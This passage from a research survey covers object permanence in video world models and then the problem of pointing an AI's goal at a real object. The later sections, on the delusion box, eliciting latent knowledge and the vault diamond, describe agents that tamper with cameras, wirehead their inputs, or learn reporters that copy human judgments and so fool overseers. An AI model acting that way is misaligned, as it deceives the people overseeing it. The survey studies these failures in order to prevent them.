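Rereading the past also explains the results when the model does not know the next viewpoint in advance. With eight rays, the linear-probe score rose from +0.21 for a fixed viewpoint to +0.55 when the model could not reread the past. When it could, the score was −0.79. These scores still cover only one step.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, run a longer test on a recurrent model, which stores information about the past in a state of 192 numbers. They change that state once, let the model run unaided for 12 steps, and compare the result with what the simulator produces for the same altered events. An edit succeeds only if the intended change lasts, the rest of the scene stays as it should, and the motion remains physically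 valid. Brodjian and colleagues point out that this method needs examples of altered events to train both the model and the edits, whereas their inverse map needs only ordinary recordings paired with the true state.

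## Can a model be built or trained to keep hidden objects?

One way to make a program track a hidden ball is to give the ball its own record and keep that record even when the ball is out of sight. Researchers built several such systems between 2019 and 2022. The systems' scores are now mostly of historical interest, but their designs show what it takes to follow a hidden object and how much of that the designers had to supply.

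### Designs with a record for each object

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes ADEPT, a system that computes an approximate belief state. A neural network finds the objects in each frame and estimates their size, position, rotation and velocity. It treats screens as thin slabs and everything else as ellipsoids, which lets it handle objects not in its training data.

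The rest of ADEPT keeps a set of guesses about the scene, called particles. Each particle is a complete list of objects and their states. At every step, a physics engine moves the objects in each particle forward. The system then gives more weight to the particles that fit the new frame, and replaces poor ones with copies of good ones. When a ball rolls behind a screen, the particles still contain a ball, and the physics engine keeps it rolling. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the particles gave to the new frame:

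$$\text{surprise}_t = -\ln \sum_m w_m\, p(o_t \mid s_t^{(m)})$$

Here $s_t^{(m)}$ is the scene in particle $m$, and $w_m$ is that particle's weight.

An ordinary physics engine never makes a ball vanish, so if a ball vanished in the video, every particle would be wrong and the method would break down. Smith and colleagues therefore let objects appear, disappear or change velocity at random, with very low probability. If the chance of disappearing were 0.001, an empty floor at the reveal would produce a surprise of about $-\ln 0.001 = 6.9$ nats, while a ball in the expected place would produce almost none.

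ADEPT, which keeps a separate record of each object, was tested on 1,512 clips in eight scenarios, including versions of the rotating screen and of Wynn's dolls. Its training clips showed objects moving without collisions or impossible events. When an object vanished behind a screen, ADEPT was right 83% of the time, while three networks without separate object records were right 50% to 52% of the time. Over all the clips, ADEPT averaged 79% and the other networks averaged 47% to 63%. One of those networks scored higher than ADEPT on the longer version of the rotating screen, 84% to 73%.

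Only the part of ADEPT that finds objects learned from video. The designers supplied the physics engine, the list of properties to track, and the assumption that objects persist. The results are good evidence that a system with these parts can pass infant tests, but they don't show whether a network could learn object permanence by itself.

PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues published in 2022, relies more on learning. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, it learns its responses to impossible events from object-centric inputs, which means that it receives information about each object separately instead of one undivided picture. PLATO has to learn how objects behave, but unlike V-JEPA, it receives scenes already divided into objects.

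### Following an object inside another

If a cone comes down over a ball and then slides across a table, a model has to track the cone to locate the ball, because the ball's last visible position and speed no longer show where it is. Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, built a dataset for this problem called LA-CATER. It has about 14,000 ten-second animations in which simple solids hide, cover and carry a small golden sphere. In the test clips, the sphere is visible in 64% of frames, under a stationary object in 29%, under a moving one in 4%, and behind something in 3%.

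The OPNet model starts with an object detector already trained on frames from the dataset. For each frame, the detector outputs a table in which each row gives the corners of a box around one object. A recurrent network then assigns a weight to each row. Ideally, nearly all the weight is on the sphere while it is visible, and moves to the cone when the cone covers it. A second recurrent network takes the weighted average of the boxes and outputs the sphere's position. OPNet is not given labels for which object is the container, but it is trained on the sphere's true position in every frame, including those in which the sphere is hidden.

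The score is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. These are the averages, in percent:

| | Visible | Behind an object | Under a stationary object | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rule | 90.1 | 47.0 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| Transformer with a recurrent layer | 90.8 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 28.3 |
| OPNet | 88.9 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 56.0 |
| OPNet, positions given only while visible | 89.0 | 81.8 | 69.0 | 27.5 |

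The handwritten rule follows the sphere until it disappears, then follows whichever object is closest to where the sphere was last seen. OPNet did no better than this rule on carried spheres, partly because of detection errors. When the researchers supplied exact bounding boxes, OPNet's score rose to 76.4%, while the rule's rose only to 59.3%, so the network had learned something the rule lacks.

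The last row of the table matters most for video models, because ordinary video doesn't come with the positions of hidden objects. When OPNet was trained without these positions, its score on carried spheres fell by half. But in their place, Shamsian and colleagues added a loss that penalizes any movement of the predicted box between frames. This encourages the network to leave the box where the sphere disappeared, which is wrong whenever something carries the sphere away. The drop is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot learn about carrying from visible frames alone.

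### Retraining V-JEPA 2 with different masks

V-JEPA 2 has no object records or position labels. In the belief probe, which examines what the model predicts for a hidden region, it lost track of a moving ball within 0.3 seconds. Xie and Alanwar trained it further and reported the results in October 2026.

The original training masks cover the same area in every frame. Xie and Alanwar also used masks that start partway through a clip and last until the end, so the model sees what is in the area before it has to predict it. They trained ViT-L, the smallest of the three models, for 16,000 steps, either with the original masks or with a mixture that included the late-starting masks and some synthetic clips of balls in boxes.

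They then ran the version of the probe with three possible worlds, in which a moving ball keeps rolling, stops where it was last visible, or vanishes. The first three columns show which world was closest to the model's prediction 0.8 seconds after the ball disappeared. The last column is from a separate test with a stationary ball, measured 1.07 seconds after the ball was hidden.

| Share of scenes (%) | Still rolling | Stopped | Gone | Stationary ball kept |
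|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 3 | 97 | 12 |
| Original masks, first run | 45 | 37 | 18 | 28 |
| Original masks, second run | 27 | 57 | 17 | 37 |
| Original masks, internet-style video | 72 | 17 | 12 | 15 |
| Mixture with late-starting masks | 10 | 82 | 8 | 100 |

With the original masks, the model learned to extrapolate the ball's motion in two of the three runs, but it usually lost a ball that wasn't moving. With the mixture, it froze the ball in place. The larger ViT-H also tended to freeze moving objects after training on natural video with a mixture of mostly late-starting masks. Freezing works for a coin under a cup but not for a ball rolling behind a screen. An ideal observer would handle both by using the object's speed before it disappeared.

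The type of mask does not fully explain the difference. On synthetic scenes of moving objects, ViT-H learned to keep both moving and stationary balls under each of three types of mask. Objects in those scenes keep moving after they enter a hidden area, so training with any of the masks rewards the same prediction. It is also unclear why more training with the original masks helped, since V-JEPA 2 had already trained with them extensively. The new runs differed from the original training in several ways, including clip length and how much of each clip was hidden, and Xie and Alanwar have not tested which difference was responsible.

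Even so, the runs show that a network that predicts features can track a hidden ball for more than a second, so the basic design does not explain the original failure.

### Three thousand steps with boxes

None of the single-mask runs on synthetic scenes taught the model that a ball stays inside a closed box. To teach this, Xie and Alanwar made animations in which a ball rolls into a box, misses it, leaves the frame, or never appears. The box closes and later opens, and in most training batches the mask covers the box's interior from the moment the box opens. They trained only ViT-H's predictor, for 3,000 steps of 12 clips each, which took less than an hour on one processor.

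Before this training, when a moving box had been closed for half a second, the model's prediction was closer to a box containing the ball than to an empty one in 5% of scenes. After training, this rose to 100%, and it stayed at 100% for boxes closed for up to 2.9 seconds. It was 0% for boxes that had never held a ball. High scores were to be expected, because the same rendering program produced the training and test clips. With natural video as the background, the model still scored between 85% and 97%.

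Xie and Alanwar then checked whether later evidence could change the prediction. They reused the scenes in which a ball rolls along a hidden band, but showed the band without a ball in the last four frames. The model trained on boxes still predicted a ball in 65 to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. A model trained on natural video with the late-starting masks predicted a ball 0.8 seconds into the gap in 63% of scenes when the band stayed hidden, and in 5% when the empty band was shown.

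They conclude that training on boxes installs a prior, meaning a fixed expectation that the ball is there, which an empty reveal does not change. The test is less clear-cut than this suggests, because the ball could have vanished just before the reveal, in which case predicting it early in the gap would be correct. If the ball was equally likely to vanish at any moment, an ideal observer would consider it more likely present than absent for about the first half of the gap, or roughly 1.5 seconds. But another model, trained on boxes and real hands, predicted the ball in at least 80% of scenes throughout the gap, and the timing of the disappearance cannot justify that.

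The work with real hands also shows how easily training can teach a shortcut. In the first attempt, the training clips showed either a coin in the hand when it closed or no coin at all. The predictor learned to predict a coin in the opened hand if the hand had held one earlier. It did so in 75% of cases where the coin was in the hand when it closed, and in 100% of cases where the coin had been removed before then.

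Xie and Alanwar fixed this by adding clips in which the coin is removed, mixing in the synthetic boxes, and training the encoder as well. On eight new events, only three of which had a version with the coin removed, the model predicted a coin every time there was one in the hand and never when it had been removed or had never been there. On 39 events from films of magic tricks, the model did much worse, predicting a coin in 56% of cases when it was in the hand and about 40% when it had been removed.

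### A higher IntPhys score without persistence

Training on boxes also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, or from 303 to 336 of the 360 pairs. To test whether the model improved because it had learned that hidden objects persist, Xie and Alanwar trained it on three variants of the same synthetic scenes, without the masks over the boxes. In one variant, objects move normally. In another, nothing moves. In the third, every object jumps to a new random position in every frame, so no object persists from one frame to the next.

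The table gives IntPhys scores under two scoring rules. The first uses a fixed two-frame context, and the second takes the lowest surprise across several context lengths. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the model still predicted a moving ball 1.07 seconds after it was hidden.

| Training scenes | IntPhys, two frames (%) | IntPhys, lowest surprise (%) | Moving ball kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
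| None | 84.2 | 70.0 | 3 |
| Normal motion | 94.3 | 93.3 | 88 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 90.6 | 18 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7 | 91.0 | 58 |

Training on scenes in which no object persists still raised the score by 4.5 points (95% interval 0.6 to 8.8) with the two-frame context, nearly half of the gain from normal motion. Xie and Alanwar attribute this part of the gain to the model getting used to how rendered scenes look. Training on scenes in which nothing moves worked almost as well on the benchmark as training on normal motion, but the resulting model usually lost track of a moving ball. Under the other scoring rule, the motionless scenes and the jumping ones did equally well.

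A model could also do well on the probe and badly on the benchmark. The model that learned to keep track of coins in real hands scored 27% and 31% on IntPhys in two training runs, far below chance.

A gain on IntPhys is therefore not enough to show that a model has become better at keeping hidden objects. V-JEPA's surprise differs only slightly between the two clips in a pair, so any training that makes rendered scenes easier to predict could change which clip has the higher surprise. A high score is still informative, because the four-clip design requires a model to relate the end of a clip to its beginning.

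The probe has a similar weakness. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that, on scenes from their own renderer, it cannot distinguish learned persistence from familiarity with the scenes combined with a tendency to copy what was last visible. Even training on randomly jumping objects raised the probe's result for a moving ball from 3% to 58%, and for a stationary ball to at least 88%. On the harder IntPhys 2, training on boxes made no difference, with scores between 51% and 54% before and after.

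### Training on 1.5 million clips

In September 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues published a much larger training set in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*. Their project, WROP, consists of 150 small programs that generate animated scenes. Ninety test permanence, with balls that roll through tunnels, screens that slide across rows of objects, and cups that change places. The other 60 test solidity, for example with gates too narrow for a ball. Each program produced 10,000 clips for training, or 1.5 million in total, and two more clips for a 300-question exam.

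A typical clip lasts five seconds. The model receives the first half and a text description, and must generate the second half, which contains the deciding event. In one scene, a turntable holding three identical cups makes half a turn, with a ball under the cup that starts at the front. The correct continuation shows the cup now at the back being lifted.

The researchers trained a 16-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 on these clips and called the result PWM-WROP. Twenty people then compared its continuations with those of 13 other models, two at a time, without knowing which model had made which. Their 361 judgments gave each model an Elo rating, the system used for chess players, in which the expected share of wins against an opponent depends on the difference in ratings:

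$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

PWM-WROP came third with a score of 1,680, behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which tied at 1,724. At that gap, either leader would win about 56% of comparisons with PWM-WROP, but the uncertainty is too large to say which of the three is best. The next-highest model that continues a clip from its last frame, Grok Imagine, scored 1,457, so PWM-WROP would win about 78% of comparisons with it.

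These ratings depend heavily on the type of model. Seven of the 13 rivals are editing models, which redraw the input clip frame by frame and so cannot show what happens after it ends. The two leaders use the clip as a reference and generate the whole event from the text, so their ratings may reflect how well they follow the description as much as how well they remember what was hidden. The raters also gave a single answer covering permanence, natural motion and agreement with the text.

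It is harder to tell whether the training worked than the ranking suggests, because the original Cosmos 3 model was not included. A larger Cosmos 3 model came eleventh, but it was entered as an editing model. The test also uses the same 150 programs as the training set, so PWM-WROP was the only model trained on versions of the test scenes, with thousands for each scene. The paper says in one place that the programs vary the speed, camera angle and lighting, but in another that the random seed changes only colors, materials and lighting while the camera and layout stay fixed. If the second description is right, a test clip could be a recolored training clip. Testing the model on programs kept out of training would show whether it had learned a general rule about hidden objects.

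PWM-WROP ranked first among the 14 models when a screen covered objects that stayed still, and third on both containers and objects passing behind things. It ranked only eighth on collisions. Each model had only about 5 to 14 comparisons per category, but these results fit the overall impression that the training helped more with hidden objects than with contact between visible ones.

### Training on what infants see

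Infants develop expectations about hidden objects without millions of animated examples. One possible reason is that what they see differs from internet video. In December 2025, Su and colleagues tested this idea by training a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of head-camera video from three children. The children were between 6 and 32 months old, and each wore a camera for about two hours a week. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 3,700 times as much video.

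The head-camera model scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, as did the other three models in the study, including a VideoMAE model trained on the same recordings. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements.

The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion. Every model scored near chance, so the benchmark cannot show whether one kind of training is better than another. The original IntPhys would have been a more sensitive test, since a model trained on only 128 hours of instructional video had scored well above chance on it. The recordings are also a small sample of a child's experience, as Su and colleagues point out. A baby awake for ten hours a day takes less than seven weeks to see as much as the 472 hours recorded.

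### Adding a memory

A video generator that forgets what is behind the camera could store earlier views and retrieve them when the camera turns back. VMem does this, but in StEvo-Bench it brought back the opening view, and the process in the scene had not advanced. Ma and colleagues conclude that memory strengthens a model's bias toward static scenes, because this kind of design rewards remembering how an object looked and doesn't help the model work out how it has changed. ADEPT uses a physics engine to work out such changes.

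The argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, VMem, whose output Ma and colleagues judged by eye. They chose VMem because many other models with a memory work only in narrow settings, such as the game Minecraft or video tours of houses. They did not compare VMem with a version without the memory, so its scenes could be static because of its training data, which is what they suspect of other models that follow camera instructions. Xie and Alanwar did not test any model with an explicit memory, and say this is the first thing they would add to their study.

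### Computing the hidden state with rules

In *State World Models* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind WROP) rely entirely on an ordinary program, rather than the network, to keep track of hidden facts. A language model first turns a description of a world into a list of facts, a set of possible actions, and rules for what each action does. The program also keeps a rough 3D layout of the scene, made of labeled boxes.

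When a user chooses an action, such as opening a chest, the program checks its record to see whether the traveler has the key and applies its rules. It then writes an instruction describing the resulting event, and an unmodified video generator draws that event. Next, a model that interprets video proposes changes to the record based on the clip, such as that an object has moved. The program accepts only changes that agree with its rules. If the generator draws an open chest when the traveler has no key, the chest stays locked in the record, and the program logs a drawing error.

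On WorldState-Bench, MiniMax-H3 with the full system got both endings right in 92% of pairs, compared with 64% when the benchmark's own prompt stated the ending. Under a stricter standard, which also requires that the wrong ending never appear, it scored 90% with the full system and 4% with the prompt that stated the ending.

The program that chooses the ending runs the same rules that define the correct answers, so it always chooses correctly, and these scores don't measure whether the system can work out a hidden fact. Every remaining error comes from drawing the event incorrectly or misjudging the clip. The prompt already stated the ending in both cases, so better knowledge of the outcome can't explain the rise from 64% to 92%. The score probably rose because the system's instruction describes only the event that should happen, while the benchmark's prompt also describes the other one.

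Zhang and colleagues also show unscored examples of the system running longer episodes of 11 to 29 turns, including a duel in which the program keeps count of each fighter's health. The count doesn't depend on the video, so it persists through any number of clips that don't show it. But the program tracks only what someone has given it a rule for. For example, a glass left under a running tap will keep filling while the camera is turned away only if the rules include the tap, the glass and the rate of flow.

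## Would passing these tests let a goal be pointed at a real object?

Suppose a machine has to keep a diamond safe on a pedestal, and it plans by predicting what a camera will show. Its designers want the goal to be about the diamond itself, even while a guard blocks the view. One approach, called pointing, is to find whatever represents the diamond in the machine's world model and use it to score plans. A model that fails the occlusion tests may have no such representation while the diamond is hidden. If the model passes, it may have a candidate, but that candidate could represent something that usually coincides with the diamond's presence, such as what a person watching the video would believe.

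### A goal about observations

A goal such as "the camera shows a diamond" is easy to write down and check, but a photograph taped over the lens satisfies it too. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the general problem by giving ideal agents a "delusion box", which is any means of changing their own inputs. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

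$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action.

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation, so it could program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

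$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that it has one. If honest work earns 0.9, that threshold rises to 91%. As long as honest work earns less than 1, strong enough evidence of a box will push the agent's confidence past the threshold.

An agent whose goal is to see a certain pattern of observations, like our diamond planner, may need far less evidence. In Ring and Orseau's setup, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If real work takes ten steps and the box can display the pattern in three, the agent will use the box even if it believes the chance that it has one is only slightly more than 1 in 128.

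An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs would also use the box, to make them predictable. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking one would not use the box constantly, because it would learn nothing about the world from inputs it had programmed itself. They argue for most of this without fully proving it, and they assume unlimited computing power. A weak planner might never find a way to cover the lens, but a better planner could.

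### A goal about the inferred world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed scoring the state of the world that an agent infers from its observations. He starts with his own dogs, which he cares about but can't see as he writes. He is confident that they are in the kitchen and, because he can't hear them, that they are resting. His conclusion that they are reasonably happy relies on object permanence.

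In Hibbard's proposal, the agent first learns a model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations. The model gives a probability to each possible sequence $z$ of hidden states, and the agent averages the utility over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

For the diamond, $u_q$ could be 1 if the diamond is on the pedestal in $z$ and 0 otherwise. The history has to include the agent's own actions, so that if the agent tapes a photograph over the lens, a good model will infer nothing about the diamond from the picture that follows.

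In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value of a single bit. The bit takes a new random value every four steps. An agent that watches the bit is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it averages $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it uses a delusion box to overwrite its view of the bit, it can only guess, and its average drops to 0.5, so the agent does not use the box.

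Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. He adds that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so it loses this reason to keep its view clear.

The choice of utility function matters too. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world and not on the delusion. But a utility function can refer to the world's state and still endorse delusion, for example if it scores the reward signal after the agent has altered it. An agent still learning which utility function is correct can also cheat by shifting the evidence toward one that is easy to satisfy.

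The method also depends on an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

A more basic difficulty is that the designers write the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes that they describe the diamond in words, images or measurements, and that software then match the description to a structure in the learned model. He acknowledges that the description may not match anything there.

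### Which part of the model is the diamond?

The description could also match the wrong thing. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that people's goals concern latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be happy, and may never find out whether they are. A forged letter from the missing person would change what they believe without giving them what they want.

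The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond. An AI that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, but the AI's own model may not contain the variable that the goal refers to. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

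Learning the goal from people's ratings does not avoid the problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they can't react to killings that the pictures leave out. The AI ends up preferring worlds in which killings stay out of the news.

Ghosts are not much of a worry for a goal about a diamond, since diamonds exist and people largely agree on what they are. Current language models also understand what people mean by "the diamond is on the pedestal", so a capable AI probably will too. But the designers also have to make the AI's plans depend on whether the diamond is really there, and if they train it on people's judgments, they reward whatever produces a favorable judgment.

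### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One model takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage, a second model learns to copy their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions with the best predicted rating. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

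If the predictor correctly anticipates what a tampered camera will show, its internal computation must reflect the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter" that uses this computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" takes the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it in human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the simulator would score higher because it would reproduce them.

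Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they expect a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, even an unlikely one. Their argument therefore doesn't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. A simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, which a network trained only on video might not have. In a follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* looks for a way to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that tampering will make it appear to stay.

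Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the people who check the answers are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that copies the checkers' judgments. If the checkers' mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs as well as possible copies those mistakes.

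If the checkers make no errors, the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal features and favor honest agents. Friedl and colleagues assume that the person and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address the pointers problem.

Researchers who work with rendered scenes can partly avoid this problem, because the rendering program records where the diamond is even when a viewer would be wrong. They could include scenes that would fool people and label them correctly. The reporter might still fail on tampering that nobody had thought to simulate.

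### Would a model share our concept of an object?

Pointing would be easier if any model that predicts well had to represent roughly the same objects as people do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

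- **Mediation:** given $\Lambda$, the two observations are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

If Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural and Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. This is because mediation requires Bob's latent to account for everything the two observations have in common, and redundancy makes $\Lambda$ part of that.

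For example, let $X_1$ be the video before a red ball rolls behind a screen, and $X_2$ the video after it comes out. Each video shows the ball's color and size. If these and other lasting features account for everything that links the two videos, together they form a natural latent. If a model makes the same predictions as a person and its latent fully explains the link, the model must then contain the ball's color and size in some form.

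The argument is much weaker for facts that can change while the object is hidden. Suppose the diamond starts on its pedestal, and in one case in ten a thief takes it while a guard blocks the view. The earlier video leaves $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$ bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond will be there at the reveal. There would be just as much uncertainty without the video, so redundancy fails completely. The theorem allows for small errors, but when the error is this large, it guarantees nothing about how another model represents the theft.

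The theorem also requires the two agents' predictions to agree. When a moving ball was hidden, V-JEPA 2 tended to fill the region hiding it with background. A person would not predict that, so the theorem does not apply to V-JEPA 2 in that situation.

Even when the conditions hold, the model may have no separate variable for the ball. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because a complete record of the earlier video already accounts for what it shares with the later one. A stateless video model that rereads old frames does something similar. One could work out the ball's color from those frames, but the model might keep no lasting record of the ball for a goal to refer to.

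A further problem is distinguishing a particular object from an exact copy. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, the videos before and after the swap look the same. Only the diamond's path distinguishes it from the copy, and neither video shows that path. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using a few examples, such as an ideal gas or dogs in general, and calls for a more careful distinction between the category of balls and one specific ball.

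Some observations have no natural latent, such as the example in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias explains what the flips have in common, but no single flip reveals it. Wentworth also acknowledges in his progress report, *The Plan* (2025), that the theory does much less to specify how to represent shared information than to identify which information is shared. Someone trying to find the diamond among a network's features needs to know how the network represents it.

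### The diamond, the camera and the viewer

Three questions about the diamond can have different answers at any moment: whether it is in the vault, whether the camera shows it, and whether a person watching the footage believes it is there.

| Situation | Diamond is there | Camera shows it | Viewer believes it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
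| Guard blocks the view | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thief takes it behind the guard | No | No | Yes |
| Thief takes it and covers the lens with a photograph of it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone covers the lens with a photograph of an empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |

If researchers look for a "diamond" feature using only scenes where the diamond is in plain view, they could find one that tracks any of the three. Adding scenes with a guard rules out a feature that tracks only the picture. They need scenes like those in the last three rows to rule out a feature that tracks the viewer's belief.

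Even those scenes help only if the model's input contains some sign of what happened. Let $D$ be the event that the diamond is there, $E_M$ the model's evidence, and $E_V$ the viewer's evidence. A feature can at best track $P(D \mid E_M)$, while a viewer who reasons well assigns $D$ the probability $P(D \mid E_V)$. If the model and the viewer have only the same video and the same knowledge of how the world works, these probabilities are equal in every clip, so adding more clips will not separate them.

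This is the situation in most occlusion tests:

| Test | Does it separate the object from the current picture? | Does it separate the object from an attentive viewer's belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Same history, different outcomes (IntPhys, the belief probe) | Yes | No, because neither the model nor the viewer can tell which outcome is coming |
| Different histories, same current view (a coin in a closed hand) | Yes | No, because the viewer also saw whether the coin was there |
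| A process that continues out of view (StEvo-Bench) | Yes | No, because the viewer also expects the butter to go on melting |
| A second recording that follows the object (PersistBench) | Yes | No, because only the researchers have the second recording |
| A hidden fact given in the prompt (WorldState-Bench) | Yes | Only for a viewer who has not read the prompt |
| Filmed magic tricks | Yes | Only if the film contains a clue that viewers miss |

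WorldState-Bench comes close, but someone who sees only the picture has no reason to think the traveler either has a key or lacks one. The test can therefore distinguish the fact from a viewer's ignorance, but not from a viewer's false belief.

To create a false belief, researchers have to give the model evidence that the viewer lacks. Suppose the viewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond is still behind the guard. The model also receives the reading of a scale under the pedestal, which is wrong 1% of the time. If the scale shows that the pedestal is empty, the model should put the probability that the diamond is there at

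$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.08.$$

A feature that tracks the diamond should fall sharply, while one that tracks the viewer's belief should stay high. But a feature that only copies the scale's reading would also pass. To rule this out, researchers would need to vary which evidence reveals the theft and include cases where other evidence shows that the scale is wrong.

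The model can also have an advantage over a person who receives the same data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its camera and laser-scanner readings to a person who cannot interpret the scanner's output. The drone may then estimate the shapes and distances of nearby objects much better than the person can.

### An experiment on false beliefs in infants

Developmental psychologists have already designed an experiment that separates an object's location from a person's belief about where it is. In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005), Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon showed infants a woman who hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box next to a yellow one. In one condition, the toy then moved to the yellow box while she could not see it. Infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than when she reached into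 the green box, where she had left it. If she had watched the toy move to the yellow box, infants looked longer when she reached into the green box.

The infants had seen every move themselves, so their expectations about her reach depended on what she had seen and not only on where the toy was. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman objected in 2005 that infants might not understand beliefs and might have learned only that people search for things where they last saw them.

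Attempts to replicate the result have been mixed. Birgit Träuble and colleagues reported a similar result with 15-month-olds in 2010, but several later groups, including Lindsey Powell and colleagues in 2018, did not reproduce the effect. Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Victoria Southgate replied that changes in procedure could explain the failures. It is still unsettled whether infants understand false beliefs. The design is still useful for testing models, because the toy is in one place and the woman believes it is in another.

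For a video model, researchers could train a probe to report an object's location on clips where the viewer is right about where the object is, then test it on clips where the viewer is wrong. The paired recordings in PersistBench suggest one way to make such clips: give the model the recording that follows the object, and show the viewer only the one that turns away. If the object then does something unexpected out of the viewer's sight, the probe's output would show whether it had learned to read the object's location or the viewer's belief about it.

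### What a usable pointer needs

If a feature stops matching the diamond, a planner that relies on the feature will make mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on the kind of mismatch. This gives five requirements.

The feature has to persist while the object is hidden. If its value drops whenever something blocks the view, the planner will respond to a guard in front of the camera as it would to a thief, and it may avoid closing the vault door.

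It also has to track changes that happen out of view. If it keeps the value it had when the diamond was last visible, the planner can protect its score by turning the camera away before a theft.

The feature has to change in response to contrary evidence. If the camera turns back to an empty pedestal and the feature still indicates that the diamond is there, the planner will never look for the thief. Persistence alone can't ensure that the feature changes, since a feature stuck at "the diamond is there" also persists. Training V-JEPA 2 on closed boxes may have produced a stuck feature of this kind, because the model kept predicting a ball after the reveal showed none.

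The feature must **drive the model's predictions**, because a planner chooses between actions by comparing their predicted results. V-JEPA 2's encoder held information about a ball in a box that its predictor did not use properly, so a planner with a goal based on that information could not have relied on the predictor to show how an action would affect the ball. Researchers can test whether a feature drives predictions by editing it, but the edit may affect more than they intended. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that altering a single feature often affected many concepts, even in idealized settings, so an edit meant to remove the diamond might also remove the guard.

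Finally, the feature has to **stay accurate under optimization**. A planner searches for actions that give the feature a high value, so it will tend to find cases where the feature is wrong. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* connects this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a poor guide once someone optimizes for it, and argues that an approximate version of people's values is almost never good enough.

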